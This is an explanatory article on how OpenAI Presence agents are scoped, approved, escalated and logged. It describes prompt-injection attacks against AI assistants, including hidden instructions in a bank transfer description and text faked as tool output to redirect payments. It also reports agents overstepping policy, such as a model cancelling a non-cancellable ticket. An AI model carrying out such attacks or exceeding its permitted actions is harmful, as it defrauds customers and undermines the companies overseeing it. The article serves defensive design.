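# How OpenAI Presence limits agent access, hands cases to people and uses session logs

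## What OpenAI Presence is and what it is meant to control

OpenAI Presence is a product for running AI agents that talk to people on a company's behalf, by telephone or chat, and can also act in the company's computer systems. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced it on 22 July 2026. A bank or an insurer that lets such an agent look up accounts and issue refunds has to decide how much access to give it and how staff will control what it does with that access. Presence includes controls for both: a narrow job for each agent, company rules on what needs approval, a way to pass cases to staff, and records of live conversations that help the company correct the agent later.

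### The launch and the terms of sale

According to the launch announcement (OpenAI, 2026), each deployment starts with one specific job, such as resolving billing issues, supporting insurance claims or handling employees' IT requests. The agent receives only the knowledge and system access that the job requires. The company using the agent decides what it may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. Presence supports voice and chat, and OpenAI mentions customer support, outbound sales and "high-risk internal workflows" as possible uses.

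OpenAI's product page gives a longer list of six uses: customer support, demand generation (answering and sorting potential buyers), insurance claims, human resources, the IT help desk and procurement. The stakes differ a good deal between them. An agent that sorts sales leads mostly adds notes to contact records, while a help-desk agent that resets passwords could open an employee's account to anyone who gets past its identity check.

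OpenAI offers Presence to eligible enterprises under what it calls limited general availability, and a company cannot sign up and configure it alone. According to an OpenAI help article, access depends on how well the workflow fits, how ready the customer is and how much delivery capacity is free. Deployments are led by OpenAI's forward deployed engineers, who work inside the customer's project, and selected systems integrators, the consulting firms that connect business software. In May 2026, OpenAI launched a majority-owned business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to place more such engineers in client organisations, and agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro for its roughly 150 engineers and deployment specialists (OpenAI, 2026).

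According to the help article, a typical project begins with the outcomes the customer wants and the first workflows to automate. The team then connects the necessary systems and encodes policies, permissions and escalation paths. Security, privacy and legal review follows, then testing, then a staged release. This process suggests that people from OpenAI or an integrator help decide what the agent can access, and that permissions are specific to each project, so there is no standard set that an outsider could look up.

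### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A simple chatbot only replies to messages, so a wrong answer does harm through the person who relies on it. An agent can do harm directly because it can change records or move money. Both may run on the same language model, with different software around it.

In an agent, the model receives the user's request, the company's instructions and a list of tools, which are operations in outside software that the model may request. It then produces either a reply or a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in the details. For example, a call might name an invoice-lookup tool and supply an account number and a month. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or replies to the user. One customer question can lead to several tool calls.

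The model can reach a billing database only through the program that executes its calls, so that program is the natural place to refuse calls the company has not allowed. A limit written only in the model's instructions is weaker, because the model may misapply it and a determined user may find wording that gets around it. OpenAI has not published which component of Presence checks the calls.

OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) identifies GPT-Live-1 as the model behind Presence's real-time voice. GPT-Live-1 can listen and speak at the same time, and it can delegate reasoning and tool calls to a separate text model while the conversation continues. Presence seems likely to use it this way, but this is unconfirmed. The help article says that OpenAI chooses the models for each workflow and that the configuration "may combine real-time interaction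 with deeper reasoning or tool execution", which is consistent with delegation. If Presence does delegate, the model that talks to the caller is not the one that requests a refund, so anyone tracing a mistake would need to know what passed between the two.

### One billing call

OpenAI's announcement uses a billing issue as an example of a Presence job and divides the job into five stages: understanding the request, verifying the customer, looking up account information, applying company policy and taking an approved action. The following call uses invented details to illustrate these stages.

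A customer of a telephone company calls about two charges for the same month. The agent has to find out what the caller wants, which might be to get a refund, hear an explanation or cancel the contract. The agent needs no access to company systems for this, but a misunderstanding here will affect the rest of the call.

Next the agent verifies the caller. The company's identity system could send a code to the number on file and return only a yes or no to the agent. The agent could instead retrieve the customer's stored security answers and compare them with the caller's, which also verifies the caller but exposes more data. OpenAI leaves the authentication method to each deployment.

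Once the caller is verified, the agent uses a tool call to retrieve the invoices, which show both charges. It then applies the company's policy. If the company refunds duplicate charges of up to $50 without review, the model still has to judge whether these charges are duplicates or whether the customer pays for a second line on the same account. The refund is the approved action, an operation the company allows the agent to carry out. For a $400 charge, the company might require an approval step, where the agent must get permission before it acts, or might send the call to a member of staff.

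For most of this call the agent only reads data, but a mistaken lookup can still disclose a customer's details to a stranger. Issuing a refund by mistake costs the company money. OpenAI lists verification before the account lookup, which is the safe order, but does not say whether software enforces that order or the model is only instructed to follow it.

OpenAI uses Presence for its own English-language phone support, where the agent verifies callers, uses account information and takes approved actions. OpenAI says the agent resolves 75% of inbound issues without human help.

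### Least privilege and oversight

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. The rule also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

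The paper's glossary defines a permission as one kind of allowed access, with reading and writing as separate permissions. An agent that explains bills therefore needs permission to read invoices but not to change them.

OpenAI's promise of "only the knowledge and system access required for that job" nearly restates the 1975 principle. How much protection it gives depends on how the company defines the job. "Resolving billing issues" might mean explaining an invoice, or it might include cancelling contracts and changing bank details. Even a narrow job can come with too much access. If the agent's credentials open every customer's account, it can reach all of them during a call about one. A fair test is to check, for each permission, whether the job would fail without it and whose records it exposes.

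The principle matters more for a language model than for most programs. Engineers can work out much of what conventional code will do by reading it, but a model's next step depends partly on what the caller says, so nobody can list in advance every tool call it will make. Its permissions limit the harm a bad tool call can do.

Oversight is people's ability to see what an agent does, stop or correct it, and change how it behaves. A company can have one of these abilities without the others. A supervisor who reads a log the next morning can see an improper refund but is too late to stop it. A support worker who takes over a call can stop the agent in that case but may have no authority to change the policy that caused the mistake.

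OpenAI's help article lists controls related to all of these abilities. Session records and action histories let staff see what happened. Approval steps, guardrails (checks that can intervene during a live session) and escalation to a person can be used to stop or correct the agent. Tests of new versions, controlled rollout and rollback (returning to an earlier version) support changes to it. OpenAI introduces the list with "Depending on the deployment, these can include", so a particular agent may lack some of these controls.

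Saltzer and Schroeder also used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. An approval step in Presence could serve the same purpose if a person gives the approval. OpenAI's announcement leaves the choice of approver to the company's policies.

### Where Presence came from, and what it is not

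On 29 September 2025, nearly ten months before the launch, OpenAI (2025) described the system that its support department had built to handle millions of requests a year. It started as a simple program for answering questions. The team then used the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, to extend it to actions such as refunds, invoices and incident lookups, which added risk.

That system had many of the parts OpenAI now sells. Staff could replay an agent's runs and inspect its tool calls to find the cause of a fault. Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, checked tone, correctness and adherence to policy. Support workers flagged strong and weak conversations, which became tests that ran continuously on live traffic. They could also propose classifiers when they noticed a new pattern.

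It is reasonable to see this system as a forerunner of Presence, because their functions overlap and Presence now runs OpenAI's telephone support, but OpenAI has not explained how the two are related. The 2025 account describes components in more detail than anything published on Presence, and Presence may not keep the same traces or use the same toolkit.

Two other OpenAI products have similar names or purposes. One is ChatGPT Workspace Agents, which a company's employees create, share and manage within ChatGPT and Slack. Kobsik (2026), in *OpenAI Presence wants to make AI agents production-ready for businesses*, describes these agents as mostly for internal use, whereas Presence is for production work in both customer service and internal workflows. According to the help article, OpenAI or a partner scopes and deploys each Presence agent, and nobody can create one through the Workspace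 Agents interface.

Business Agents arrived later, in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* that eligible American online businesses can launch an agent that chats with shoppers inside ChatGPT, and can pay to promote it as an advertisement. OpenAI's published information about the controls on either product is not evidence about Presence.

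### Customers and news since July

The only named deployment of Presence that OpenAI describes as in operation is its own telephone line. OpenAI calls Presence "battle-tested" and introduces its customers under the heading "Proven in leading enterprises", but it describes those customers as only exploring or testing the product. The Spanish bank BBVA "is exploring" voice support for everyday banking needs in Mexico. SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, "is testing" customer conversations in Japanese. IAG, a company that OpenAI names only by those initials, "is exploring" support during surges in demand, such as during severe weather.

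Two of the named companies, BBVA and SoftBank Corp., also have a commercial tie to OpenAI as founding partners of the OpenAI Deployment Company. BBVA also calls itself a design partner for Presence. Their involvement is therefore weaker evidence than a purchase by an unconnected firm would be, though these ties don't make their interest in the product any less real.

Little appears to have changed since the launch. The September announcement of GPT-Live-1 confirmed the voice model but named no new Presence customer. On the product's undated website, OpenAI still describes Presence as being in limited general availability, with no self-service. No independent test of a Presence agent seems to have been published, so the performance figures in circulation are OpenAI's own.

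### What OpenAI has not published

The public documents describe what Presence is for in some detail and how it works in very little. Several omissions bear directly on least privilege and oversight:

- The architecture, including which program compares a tool call with the agent's permissions before carrying it out.
- The design of credentials. An agent might use one powerful account for every call, or a temporary pass that opens only the verified caller's records.
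- The format of session logs. OpenAI mentions session records and action histories without specifying whether they hold the full details of each tool call and its result.
- The thresholds for escalation, such as how uncertain the agent must be, or how large a refund, before a person takes the case.
- The price. OODA Loop's *OpenAI unveils Presence* also notes that OpenAI has not disclosed it. A fee for each case resolved without staff, for example, would give OpenAI a financial interest in fewer handoffs.

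Some of these gaps exist because OpenAI settles the details with each customer. These include features, models, channels, data handling and price, as well as what the system logs, how it masks sensitive information, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. The help article refers customers to the security documents and contract for their own deployment for such details. One company using Presence could therefore remove card numbers from its logs and delete the logs after a month, while another keeps everything for years.

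## How access is limited to one job

An agent's scope is the knowledge, systems and actions available to it for its job. For Presence, OpenAI has published only the principle of a narrow scope and the order of work. The rest has to come from ordinary access-control practice, which leaves the customer several decisions.

### From the job to the scope

Limiting access starts with choosing the agent's job. If a telephone company picks billing issues, the project team lists the knowledge the job needs, such as the price list, the refund policy and an explanation of taxes and fees. The team should choose individual documents instead of connecting the whole company library, because a caller may be able to coax an agent into repeating anything it can read. For example, an internal manual that gives the refund size at which staff start a fraud review would be useful to a fraudster.

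OpenAI says a Presence agent can connect to business software "through APIs and tools with scoped permissions". An API lets one program send requests to another, and a scoped permission covers only certain operations or records. A scoped permission could let an agent read every invoice the company has ever issued, but not payroll or contracts. A narrower one, which would be far safer, could let it read only one caller's invoices for the next ten minutes. OpenAI has not published how finely Presence divides permissions.

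Finally, the team excludes all other access. OpenAI promises "only" the access that the job requires, which implies a list of allowed operations, with all others blocked, although OpenAI does not describe the mechanism. A list of forbidden operations would be weaker, because if engineers later gave the billing system a way to issue account credit, the agent could use it until somebody added it to the list.

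### An illustrative billing agent

The table shows a possible narrow scope for the telephone company's billing agent. Every entry is invented, and the refund cap is $100, higher than in the earlier example call, to keep the sums simple.

| System | Access | Whose records | Limits on each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Request a check, receive yes or no | The account the caller claims | Three failed attempts per account per day |
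| Invoices | Read | Verified caller only | Last 24 months, card numbers hidden |
| Price list and refund policy | Read | No customer records | Current approved version |
| Refunds | Create | Verified caller only | One per charge, never more than the charge; $100 per refund; $5,000 a day across all sessions; paid to the original payment method |
| Case notes | Add | Verified caller only | No editing or deleting of earlier notes |
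| Contracts, bank details, phone numbers | None | None | Staff only |

"Write" access would be too broad for this agent because it would cover cancelling refunds and editing their records, while the job only requires creating them. Refunds can go only to the original payment method, so someone who tricks the agent into refunding another customer's charge cannot collect the money.

A cap on each refund limits the cost of a single mistake but not how often it happens. Suppose callers find a story that reliably gets them a refund they are not owed, and they use it in 1,000 sessions. At $100 each, the company loses $100,000 even though no refund exceeds the cap. A daily total of $5,000 would stop payments after 50 such refunds, so if all 1,000 sessions came on one day, the company would lose at most $5,000.

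More generally, if *n* manipulated sessions each win one refund of up to *c* dollars, and the company pays at most *D* dollars a day for *d* days, the loss cannot exceed the smaller of *n* × *c* and *d* × *D*. The daily limit slows the loss, but someone still has to notice the fraud. With these figures, a fraud that goes unnoticed for three days can cost up to $15,000, and one that goes unnoticed for 20 days can cost the full $100,000.

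Legitimate refunds also count towards the total. If the company normally refunds $4,000 a day, a billing fault that charges many people twice could use up the limit by mid-morning. An attacker could also use it up on purpose. The agent would then have to send the remaining cases to staff. The company should therefore base the limit on its usual refund volume and plan for days when that limit is too low.

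An instruction to the model cannot enforce a daily payment limit, because each session normally contains one conversation and the model has no information about payments made in other sessions. The payment software has to keep the running total and reserve each amount before paying it. Without the reservation, 200 simultaneous calls could each pass a check against the same total and together exceed the limit.

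### Instructions and enforced limits

The $100 cap could be either kind of limit. The company can write "never refund more than $100" in the agent's instructions, or it can configure the refund service to reject larger requests. A caller may persuade the agent to break the instruction, but the refund service would still reject the request because it checks only the amount.

Access can be limited partly through credentials, the keys or tokens that the agent's software presents to other systems. If a credential doesn't include permission to cancel contracts, the contract system rejects the attempt. Many credentials grant only broad permissions, such as creating refunds. Finer limits need a server-side check, a program outside the model that inspects the details of each tool call. For a refund, it would confirm that the invoice belongs to the verified caller, that no earlier refund covers the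 same charge, that the amount doesn't exceed the charge or the refund cap, and that the refund would not push the day's total over its limit.

Current models are fairly good at keeping to spending limits on their own, but most still make mistakes. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Three models completed 79 of the tasks without a payment or budget error. Nine of the 12 fell for a seller's trap at least once, mostly by paying twice or accepting a price above the listed one.

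*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) directly compares models with and without an enforced check. In a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, people tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into sending money where its policy did not allow. Uchibeke replayed the 4,371 attacks against 14 models, once with the model alone and once with a program checking each transfer before it went through. Three of the configurations allowed payments only to approved recipients. In these, the models alone paid somebody else in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.18%. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, while 25,370 runs still included a successful payment.

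Attackers caused 112 of the 140 wrong payments by typing text that looked like the output of the bank's own recipient-verification tool. This worked on seven of the models. The check was unaffected because it compared the actual recipient with the approved list and never read the conversation.

In another configuration, the agent had no permission to pay anyone, but its instructions told the model to call the transfer tool anyway and said that a guard would intercept the call. Money moved in 5,362 of 22,320 runs without the guard and in none of the 20,109 runs with it. These figures show the danger of writing instructions that assume a check is installed when it isn't. They do not measure how easily attackers fool a model.

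The experiment has important limits. Uchibeke's company develops the check, and the study did not measure how often it would block legitimate payments. Five models made no wrong payments even without it. The check also did not address manipulated payments to approved recipients. In the billing example, a caller who lies convincingly about a $90 charge on their own account would pass every server-side check in the table.

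### Whose authority the agent uses

*The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates code) that had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory. The same directory held the computer company's billing file. A user who had no right to write to that file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The paper's title became the name for this kind of fault, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

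A billing agent can fail in the same way. Many business systems give software a standing service account, a login that belongs to a program and is always valid. If the agent's account can open every customer's records, a caller can ask for their sister's bill and read out her account number. The billing system will return the invoice because it receives a valid request from a trusted program, so the model's judgment is the only safeguard against giving the caller the sister's information.

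The alternative is to tie access to the verified caller. At the start of the call, the agent cannot open any account. Once the caller passes the identity check, the identity system issues a token that opens only the caller's account until the call ends. The agent's software attaches this token to each request, so the model's output doesn't determine whose records are opened. A request for the sister's bill therefore fails, even if the caller persuades the agent to make it.

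This makes access depend on verifying the caller, so the identity check is the obvious target for an attacker. Someone who can pass as the sister gets her invoices. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes tests of AI customer-service chatbots by Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti. Some chatbots did not properly check who was asking. A forged sender address made De Ceukelaire's request look like a genuine customer's, and the chatbot then sent a phishing email from its company's address. Companies paid more than $50,000 in rewards for the flaws De Ceukelaire reported.

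Tying access to the caller also creates practical difficulties. An older billing system may accept only a service account, so the company needs an intermediate program that holds the account's credentials and checks the caller's token before passing a request on. A carer or an accountant may also have a good reason to call about someone else's bill. The company then has to record their authority to do so where the identity system can check it, or leave such calls to staff.

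OpenAI has not published which arrangement Presence uses. Its developer website lists "agent identity" among the controls for persistent agents that OpenAI runs itself, but the description does not mention Presence. An agent identity would help staff trace which program made a request, but it would not by itself stop the agent from opening the wrong customer's account.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means putting text or speech into an agent's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives the company's instructions, the caller's words and tool results together, with no reliable separation between instructions and information. A caller can attempt it directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read later, such as an email or a note on an account. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible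 Design for OpenClaw*, note that content that would only spoil a chatbot's answer can make an agent with privileges retrieve secrets or transfer data.

In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a flaw that their security company, Blue41, found while testing the AI assistant of bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent €0.02 to a customer account and put instructions in the transfer's description. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description, and the hidden instructions could turn its reply into a personalised phishing message. This report of the test comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

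In 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, used the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three capabilities is missing.

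A customer-service agent is likely to have all of them, because it reads account records, listens to strangers and replies to them. A company can hardly remove the conversation, but it can limit the private data to what the caller is already entitled to see. A malicious caller who takes complete control of the billing agent in the table can then extract only their own invoices. This does not help in a case like bunq's, where the attacker was a third party and the victim was the customer using the assistant. In such a case, the company would need to keep outsiders' free text away from the model or restrict what the assistant can put in a reply.

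Narrow scope does little to prevent a successful injection, but it reduces the damage one can do. An attacker who controls the example agent can obtain refunds within the set limits, while one who controls an agent with a service account and permission to change bank details could redirect payments across the whole customer base.

### How well enforced permissions work in tests

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that enforces an agent's permissions and tested it under injection attacks. The system checks every tool call against a list of rules and blocks any call that matches none of them. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the details of the call, for example allowing messages to one named recipient.

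A language model drafts the rules from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data, and it can propose changes during the task. A separate program compares the old and new rules using strict logic. Changes that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but any change that adds permissions needs approval, even if an injected instruction tricks the model into proposing it.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as many ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, every proposed widening of the agent's access was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed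 approval.

Two of the comparisons are relevant to Presence. With the initial rules fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, so even permissions that never adapt gave most of the protection. With a simpler defence that removed whole tools without checking the details of each call, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks. A billing agent whose refund tool has no conditions is closer to that simpler defence.

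These results came from tests on GPT-4o, now an old model, using attack texts written in advance. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which a language model rewrote the injection over six rounds based on which versions had worked. Against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, this attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. Progent reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by up to seven percentage points.

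CaMeL, a system published in 2025, takes a stricter approach. One model writes the whole plan as a program, based on the user's request, before it sees any data from the tools. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted content cannot steer an important action. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences they tested, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), engineers must document the format of every tool's output in advance, because the plan has to handle results that the model has not yet seen. The approach would probably work badly for telephone calls, since callers reveal what they want bit by bit.

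Other designs lost fewer points or gave less protection. ROPE, which accepts a sensitive detail such as a payee only if it can trace it back to the user, lost at most seven points. DRIFT lost 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Filters that try to recognise malicious text did worst against adaptive attacks. One of them, PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones, and it cut completed tasks by a quarter to a half.

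These results are difficult to apply to customer service because the tests of Progent and the other defences in *AutoDojo* assume that the user is honest and that the attacker hides in the data. A Presence caller may be the attacker. If software wrote an agent's permissions from a fraudulent caller's request, it might well permit the fraud. The company's fixed limits therefore have to take priority over anything derived from the call. Progent supports this through rules that apply to every task. Uchibeke's experiment is a closer match in this respect because the attackers were the people talking to the agent.

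Checks on tool calls also don't cover what the agent says. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies this as a main limitation of Progent, along with its dependence on correct and complete rules. Such checks would not stop a phishing message spoken or typed to a customer, as in the bunq test.

Newer models resist many injections without help. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model control of a cryptocurrency wallet for 20 short runs, 12 of which contained an injection. Most of the attacks failed because the model ignored or declined them. But both models proposed sending money to a fake service in the documentation, and a list of approved destinations stopped the payment. The test was small, and awareness of the test environment may have made the models more careful. The results suggest that enforced permissions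 will need to stop fewer attacks as models improve, and that several models will miss some of the same attacks.

### When the job is too broad

The protection described so far depends on the agent having a job narrow enough that the access it needs can be listed. A job defined as "handle customer service" would justify access to nearly every system that holds customer data. AgentPedia, an online guide to AI agents, suggests a much narrower job, in which the agent resolves duplicate subscription charges up to a set amount after an identity check and escalates everything else. An engineer can work out from that description which records and operations the agent needs.

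Vague tasks are also easier to attack. Ma and colleagues grouped their test tasks by how much the user left to outside content. When the user specified no action and told the agent to do whatever was in a document or list, fixed attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two groups with more precise requests. Telling a procurement agent to "process the supplier's paperwork" would be similarly vague, because the supplier writes the paperwork.

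A company can split a broad job between several agents, each with its own permissions, though a caller with two problems may then need to be transferred. It can also keep one agent and grant permissions in stages. The agent would start with no access, find out what the caller wants and receive only the permissions needed for that request. The software that grants them should follow fixed rules for which permissions each request allows, because otherwise a caller could persuade the agent to get broader access.

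### The password-reset problem

A help-desk agent can be dangerous even with a single, well-defined permission. OpenAI lists "password resets and account access" among the requests that a Presence IT agent can resolve. The agent needs permission to reset passwords to do that job, so the permission satisfies the principle of least privilege. But a reset can give whoever receives it access to everything the employee's account can open, including email, payroll or the company's source code.

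Verification is hardest for password resets because the employee has lost the usual proof of identity. Questions about a manager's name or a start date are weak checks, since an outsider may find the answers online. A safer design would let the agent trigger a reset but never see or choose the new password. The identity system would send the reset link to a device the employee had already registered, and the agent could not register a new device in the same session. The company could also exclude administrators' accounts, limit resets per hour and alert the employee through a second channel.

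These measures reduce the number of cases the agent can finish. An employee who has lost both their password and their registered phone needs help from a person, perhaps a manager who can recognise them. OpenAI says its IT agents apply security policies and send complex issues to the right teams, but it has not published how a Presence agent would verify an employee before a reset.

### When the scope grows

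An agent that starts with access for one job can gain more access as a company gives it new jobs. OpenAI presents expansion as an advantage of Presence, since companies can reuse their policies and evaluations and "expand to new use cases without starting over". Reusing tested policies is sensible, but adding permissions to the same credentials is riskier, because every call then has the permissions for every job the agent has been given.

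A new permission can also create a security risk when combined with old ones. Suppose the telephone company's identity check sends a code to the phone number on file. Customers often ask the billing agent to update that number, so the company gives the agent permission to do it. Each permission looks reasonable for a customer-service agent, but a caller who persuades the agent to change the number on someone else's account will receive the codes and can pass the identity check on every later call. Reviewers who consider only the new permission would probably miss this, so they need to look at the agent's whole scope each time.

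People also get used to agents having broad access, which adds to the pressure. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) that access it would have rejected outright a year earlier had become routine. A company that uses Presence could borrow Progent's rule for its own reviews by letting anyone on the project remove a permission at once but requiring a named person to approve any addition. It could also give each permission an expiry date, so that access for a seasonal job, such as handling claims after a storm, ends unless someone shows that the agent still needs it.

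## How rules, approvals and guardrails govern each action

An agent with permission to issue refunds still needs rules about which ones it may issue alone, which need approval and which it must leave to staff. In Presence, the company sets these rules.

### Sorting actions into three classes

A company can sort most actions by asking whether it could undo a mistake, how much the mistake would cost, and how sure it is of the caller's identity. The table sorts actions this way for the telephone company's billing agent, which is allowed to refund up to $100. The entries are illustrative.

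| Proposed action | Can the company undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Caller's identity | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a tax on the price list | Yes, with a correction | Usually small | Not needed | Agent alone |
| Read out last month's invoice | No | A customer's privacy | Confirmed | Agent alone |
| Refund a $40 duplicate charge | With difficulty | $40 | Confirmed | Agent alone |
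| Refund a $90 duplicate charge | With difficulty | $90 | Confirmed | Agent, after approval |
| Refund a $40 duplicate charge | With difficulty | $40 | In doubt, because the phone number on file changed yesterday | Staff |
| Refund a $400 duplicate charge | With difficulty | $400 | Confirmed | Staff |
| Change bank details | Not once money has gone out | Every later payment | Confirmed | Staff |

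Nobody can undo reading out an invoice to a stranger, so the agent may do it alone only after the identity check.

The $40 refund appears twice because a recent change of phone number could mean that someone has taken over the account. A member of staff who takes the call can ask more questions to find out, which a supervisor who sees only a refund request cannot do. An approval step suits cases where a yes or no is enough and the agent can stay on the line.

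The $50 limit on what the agent can refund on its own should apply to the total refunded to an account over the past month. Otherwise, a caller could split $90 of false claims into two $45 charges. Software should classify each refund, since it can look up that total and the date of the last phone-number change. If the model classified refunds, a persuasive caller could get a $90 refund treated as routine.

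The customer's agreement is not an approval in this sense. Asking "Shall I refund $90 to your card?" catches misunderstandings but not fraud, because a fraudster will also say yes.

### One refund from proposal to payment

Suppose the caller's identity is not in doubt and the duplicate charge is $90. The model reads the refund policy and the invoices, concludes that the customer paid twice and produces a tool call that proposes the refund but does not yet issue it. The permission check then confirms that the refund is within the agent's enforced limits.

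Next, a guardrail can examine the conversation, which the permission check does not cover. The guardrail might be a second model that looks for signs of trouble, such as a caller who keeps changing their story until it fits the refund policy. If it finds none, the software holds the tool call because the amount is over $50, and sends the invoices and the proposed refund to a supervisor. Once the supervisor approves, the software repeats the permission check, because other refunds may have used up the daily total since the first check. If it passes, the software pays the refund.

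The approval should cover only this refund of this charge to this customer, and it should expire after a few minutes. Otherwise a caller could wait for the supervisor to approve one refund and then talk the agent into a different one.

OpenAI confirms the parts of this sequence but doesn't say how they fit together. Its help article lists "guardrails, permissions, and approval steps" as controls that define what an agent can do. The launch announcement says that guardrails "can intervene when an interaction moves outside the company's boundaries", which could mean anything from rewording a reply to ending the call. The order above is an inference, and so is the assumption that software outside the model enforces each step. The order would make sense because quick and definite checks come first and the supervisor never sees a refund that the payment software would reject. But a guardrail might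 equally monitor the conversation throughout and never inspect a tool call.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Presence to help enterprises build AI agents* (2026) is more definite than OpenAI's own wording. It describes guardrails that "block risky AI actions" and regulate how an agent uses the systems it can access.

OpenAI has published more about its other agents. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes technical limits on what Codex, its coding agent, can do and a separate approval policy for when it must ask first. A call to an outside tool always needs approval if the tool's description marks it as destructive. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before its always-on agents, called dots, take an action. Presence may well work similarly, but neither document covers it.

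### How reliably models follow a written policy

The first step in the refund example depends on the model reading the policy correctly. The best-known tests of this skill are the τ-bench family, which the customer-service AI company Sierra started in 2024. Each test gives a model a company policy, tools and a simulated customer, then checks whether the model left the company's database in the right state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for studying reliability because errors can build up over a long conversation and the rules, such as refund policies and change fees, are explicit.

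The best models still fail the airline tasks about one time in five. In OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* results of 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 ranked first at 80.0%, and 39 entries were within five points of one another. These results are weak evidence of which new model is best, because GPT-5.1 is an older model and OpenRouter, which routes requests to models from many providers, runs the test mainly to compare those providers.

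In one of OpenRouter's examples, a customer wants to cancel a ticket that the policy does not allow anyone to cancel. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, looked up the booking, cancelled it anyway and promised a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, it correctly refused.

The scores are also imprecise. An agent that does nothing passes any task where the right response is to refuse, which inflates cautious models' scores. An agent that correctly gives a saving of "$23,552.50" fails if the expected answer is "23553". The original airline test had worse problems. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists 24 of the test's 50 tasks as having known faults in the grading or the instructions, so older airline scores deserve little trust.

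A newer test is closer to real company policy, which staff often have to piece together from many documents. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added a simulated bank with 698 documents. To handle a disputed payment, the agent might have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. Giving it exactly the documents it needed raised its score only to 40%, so finding the policy was not the main difficulty. The top score has since doubled to 51.3%, achieved by Qwen3.8 Max on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, just ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7%.

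Telephone calls are harder for agents than chat. If an agent mishears one letter of a name or email address, the identity check fails, and so does every step after it. Sierra found that the best voice agent's score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, while text models that reason before answering scored about 85%. GPT-Live-1, the voice model behind Presence, became available to outside developers after April 2026.

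### Succeeding every time

Researchers measure how consistently an agent handles the same request with pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. An average success rate does not show this consistency. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass^k equals *p*ᵏ. An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts therefore has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts.

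In practice, researchers run each task *n* times and count the *c* successes. They then work out the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded, and average it over the tasks:

pass^k = average of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs has 15 fully successful pairs out of 28, so its pass^2 on that task is 54%. A different measure, pass@k, gives the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and the same six successes give a pass@2 of 96%. It suits work where someone can try several times and keep the best result. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare administration, treats pass^k as more meaningful in operation because every case has to succeed, which is also true of customer refunds.

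The 43% figure assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. Real agents find some tasks much easier than others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found this with 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds, insurance claims and IT requests, each run 20 times with each model. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. If its chance had been 66.5% on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only 0.03% of them. It actually did so on 47.5%, because it was dependable on many tasks and poor on others.

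The open model Qwen3.8-27B was less consistent. It succeeded in 51.7% of attempts, solving 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. This difference matters to a company choosing its rules. If failures are concentrated in certain kinds of request, the company can identify those requests through testing and send them to staff. If failures are scattered, it can't tell in advance which sessions will go wrong and has to rely on checks at each action.

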